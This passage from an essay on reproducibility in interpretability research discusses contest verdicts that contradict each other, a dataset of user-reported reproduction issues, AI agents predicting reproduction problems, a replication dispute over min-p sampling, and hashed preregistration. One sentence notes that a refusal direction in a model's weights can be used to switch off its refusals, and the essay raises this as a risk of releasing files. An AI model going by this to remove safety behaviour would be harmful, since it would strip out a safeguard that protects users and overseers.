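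If a paper's main contribution was not the model, participants could replace an expensive model with a similar open one and still claim a full reproduction. This rule makes sense for a paper about prompting, but it would cause particular trouble for interpretability. In the running example, replacing GPT-2 small with another model would test a different claim, because head 9.9 of the new model may do something else.

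The conflicting verdicts are the most useful part of the record. According to the user who rebuilt the leaderboard, the 405 claims with both verdicts come from 240 papers. Abid's total of 242 may reflect a different date or method of counting. Of the 267 claims that ProCreations had falsified, 142 were verified in somebody else's logbook.

One of these conflicts concerned a mathematical claim that covered values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 at 60 widths and found that the claim failed. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths and found that it held. That participant also saw a miss at 0.66 and attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each supported its own conclusion. Someone who reads only "verified" would not learn that the claim failed at 2/3, which is the more informative result.

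At least one participant, Hong, included checksums with some reproductions, although the rules did not require them.

### Problems that users report

Most people who try to rerun a paper never write a logbook, but some file an issue, a public report on the project's GitHub page, when they get stuck. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects 7,553 issues about reproducing 1,149 papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026.

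Li and colleagues kept only papers with at least one relevant issue, which left 1,149, or about 9% of those the conferences accepted. This share is not a failure rate, because repositories collect issues only when people try to run them, and popular ones can collect dozens.

The collection is better evidence of what goes wrong. Li and colleagues sorted the issues into immediate crashes, late crashes, silently wrong set-ups and silently wrong numbers. Wrong set-ups made up 52–59% of issues at every conference and track. These include settings that differ from the paper's and released files that don't fit together. A wrong configuration file will still match its digest, but a user can compare the file with the settings listed in a manifest.

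AI agents can find many of these problems before a user does. Li and colleagues gave four agents the paper and the code, withheld the issues, and asked for a ranked list of likely obstacles. The agents could not run anything. On the ICLR papers, the best one, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, had these results with its first ten guesses:

| Measure | Exact problem | Related problem or better |
|---|---|---|
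| Share of all issues found | 25.4% | 58.1% |
| Papers with at least one issue found | 59.7% | 89.7% |

The agent often found the right area of the code but not the precise fault. It did worst on late crashes and wrong numbers, which usually show up only when the code runs. GPT-5.5 also judged whether the guesses matched, which may have favoured the agent based on the same model.

Li and colleagues report a false positive rate of at most 3.5%, but this measures only how often an agent still reported a problem that the authors had already fixed, and excludes other false alarms. They separately checked 89 top-ranked guesses that matched no issue and found concrete evidence for every one, most often documentation that didn't match the repository. An audit cost $1.26 on average, so the invented researcher could easily run one before she freezes her files.

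### Why replications are rare

Second Look Research is one of the few groups set up to replicate research. It runs a replication fellowship and, according to Lan and colleagues, aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and other AI safety research in one place. Its fellows don't have to justify spending time on replication instead of new results. People on AI safety forums attribute the shortage of replications to the lack of credit, the cost, the tacit knowledge involved and the fear of giving offence.

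A replication can take a lot of work and get little recognition, as a case outside interpretability shows. Schaeffer (2026) describes retesting a paper on min-p, a method for choosing the next word when a language model writes. The paper claimed that min-p performed better than other methods. Schaeffer and colleagues gave every method the same amount of tuning on nine models, and all of them performed about equally well. The tests took about 6,000 hours of GPU time. The min-p team added missing data and withdrew some figures about how widely people used the method, but kept their main claims. Schaeffer's team contacted the chairs of ICLR 2025, where the paper had appeared, and the chairs suggested posting a comment on the review site. This is one side's account of the dispute.

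Cost is a weaker excuse for not reproducing results in interpretability, where many experiments use small public models. Lan and colleagues describe the field as unusually accessible for this reason. Rerunning the patching experiment takes minutes on a GPU. Large SAEs are expensive to retrain, but someone checking a result can usually start from the released weights.

Tacit knowledge is what the authors know but didn't write down, such as which layer numbering they used or which library version broke their code. Wang, Meng and colleagues put some of it into the guides in their ReproBridge packages. Human checkers can often get the same help by emailing the authors, but then the next checker has to ask again.

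The fear of giving offence is harder to measure. Interpretability is a small field, and a student who reports that a well-known result failed may later need its author as a reviewer, collaborator or employer. Clear evidence of who ran what can make the exchange somewhat less tense. "Your `prompts.json` gives me 0.21 for head 9.9, with the same digest and the same settings" is easier to send and to answer than "I couldn't reproduce your paper".

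AI agents make experiments easier to rerun, and they have no careers to protect. But they don't change how much credit a replication earns, and someone still has to put their name to the conclusion.

### Hashed preregistrations

Several preprints from 2026, including those by Serval and by Li and Sreedhar, have plans sealed with digests, which shows that individual authors can do this with ordinary tools. These examples don't show how common the practice is, because a search for hashed plans finds only the papers that have them. No count has been published, and the conference checklists don't provide one because they have no item for hashed plans.

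It would be easy to count approximately how many interpretability papers use hashed preregistration. A program could search a year's papers for 64-digit hexadecimal strings and links to registered plans, and a person could read the matches. Until someone does this, it would be wrong to call the practice a norm.

### The case against requiring more

New rules would be hardest on small teams. Hashing a folder takes seconds, but releasing it to strangers also means removing private information, checking licences, writing instructions and answering questions, possibly for years after the student who wrote the code has left. A company can assign an engineer to this work, but a two-person team may have to give up its next experiment or leave a small result unpublished.

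Releasing some files could also do harm. Researchers can study safety training using a direction inside a model that tracks whether the model will refuse a request, but anyone with the weights can use that direction to switch refusals off. A prompt set for testing dangerous knowledge may contain some of that knowledge. These risks apply to few results, and they don't justify withholding files such as a table of patching scores for GPT-2 small.

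Lan and colleagues want standards but think the field benefited from starting out free-form. Much interpretability research begins with someone looking through features or attention heads without a hypothesis, so a plan fixed in advance would be empty or false. A log of runs suits this work better because it records what the researcher tried without requiring her to plan it. If she finds something worth testing, she can then register a prediction.

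These objections apply more to compulsory release and preregistration than to manifests. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, MIAME, which lists the minimum information to report about a microarray experiment. Coakley and colleagues suggest that sharing should be the default and that authors who can't share should say why. A conference could combine the two ideas by asking authors for one file that lists whatever they have released, with a digest for each item, and gives a reason for any important omission. For the running example, a script could write the whole file except the reasons.
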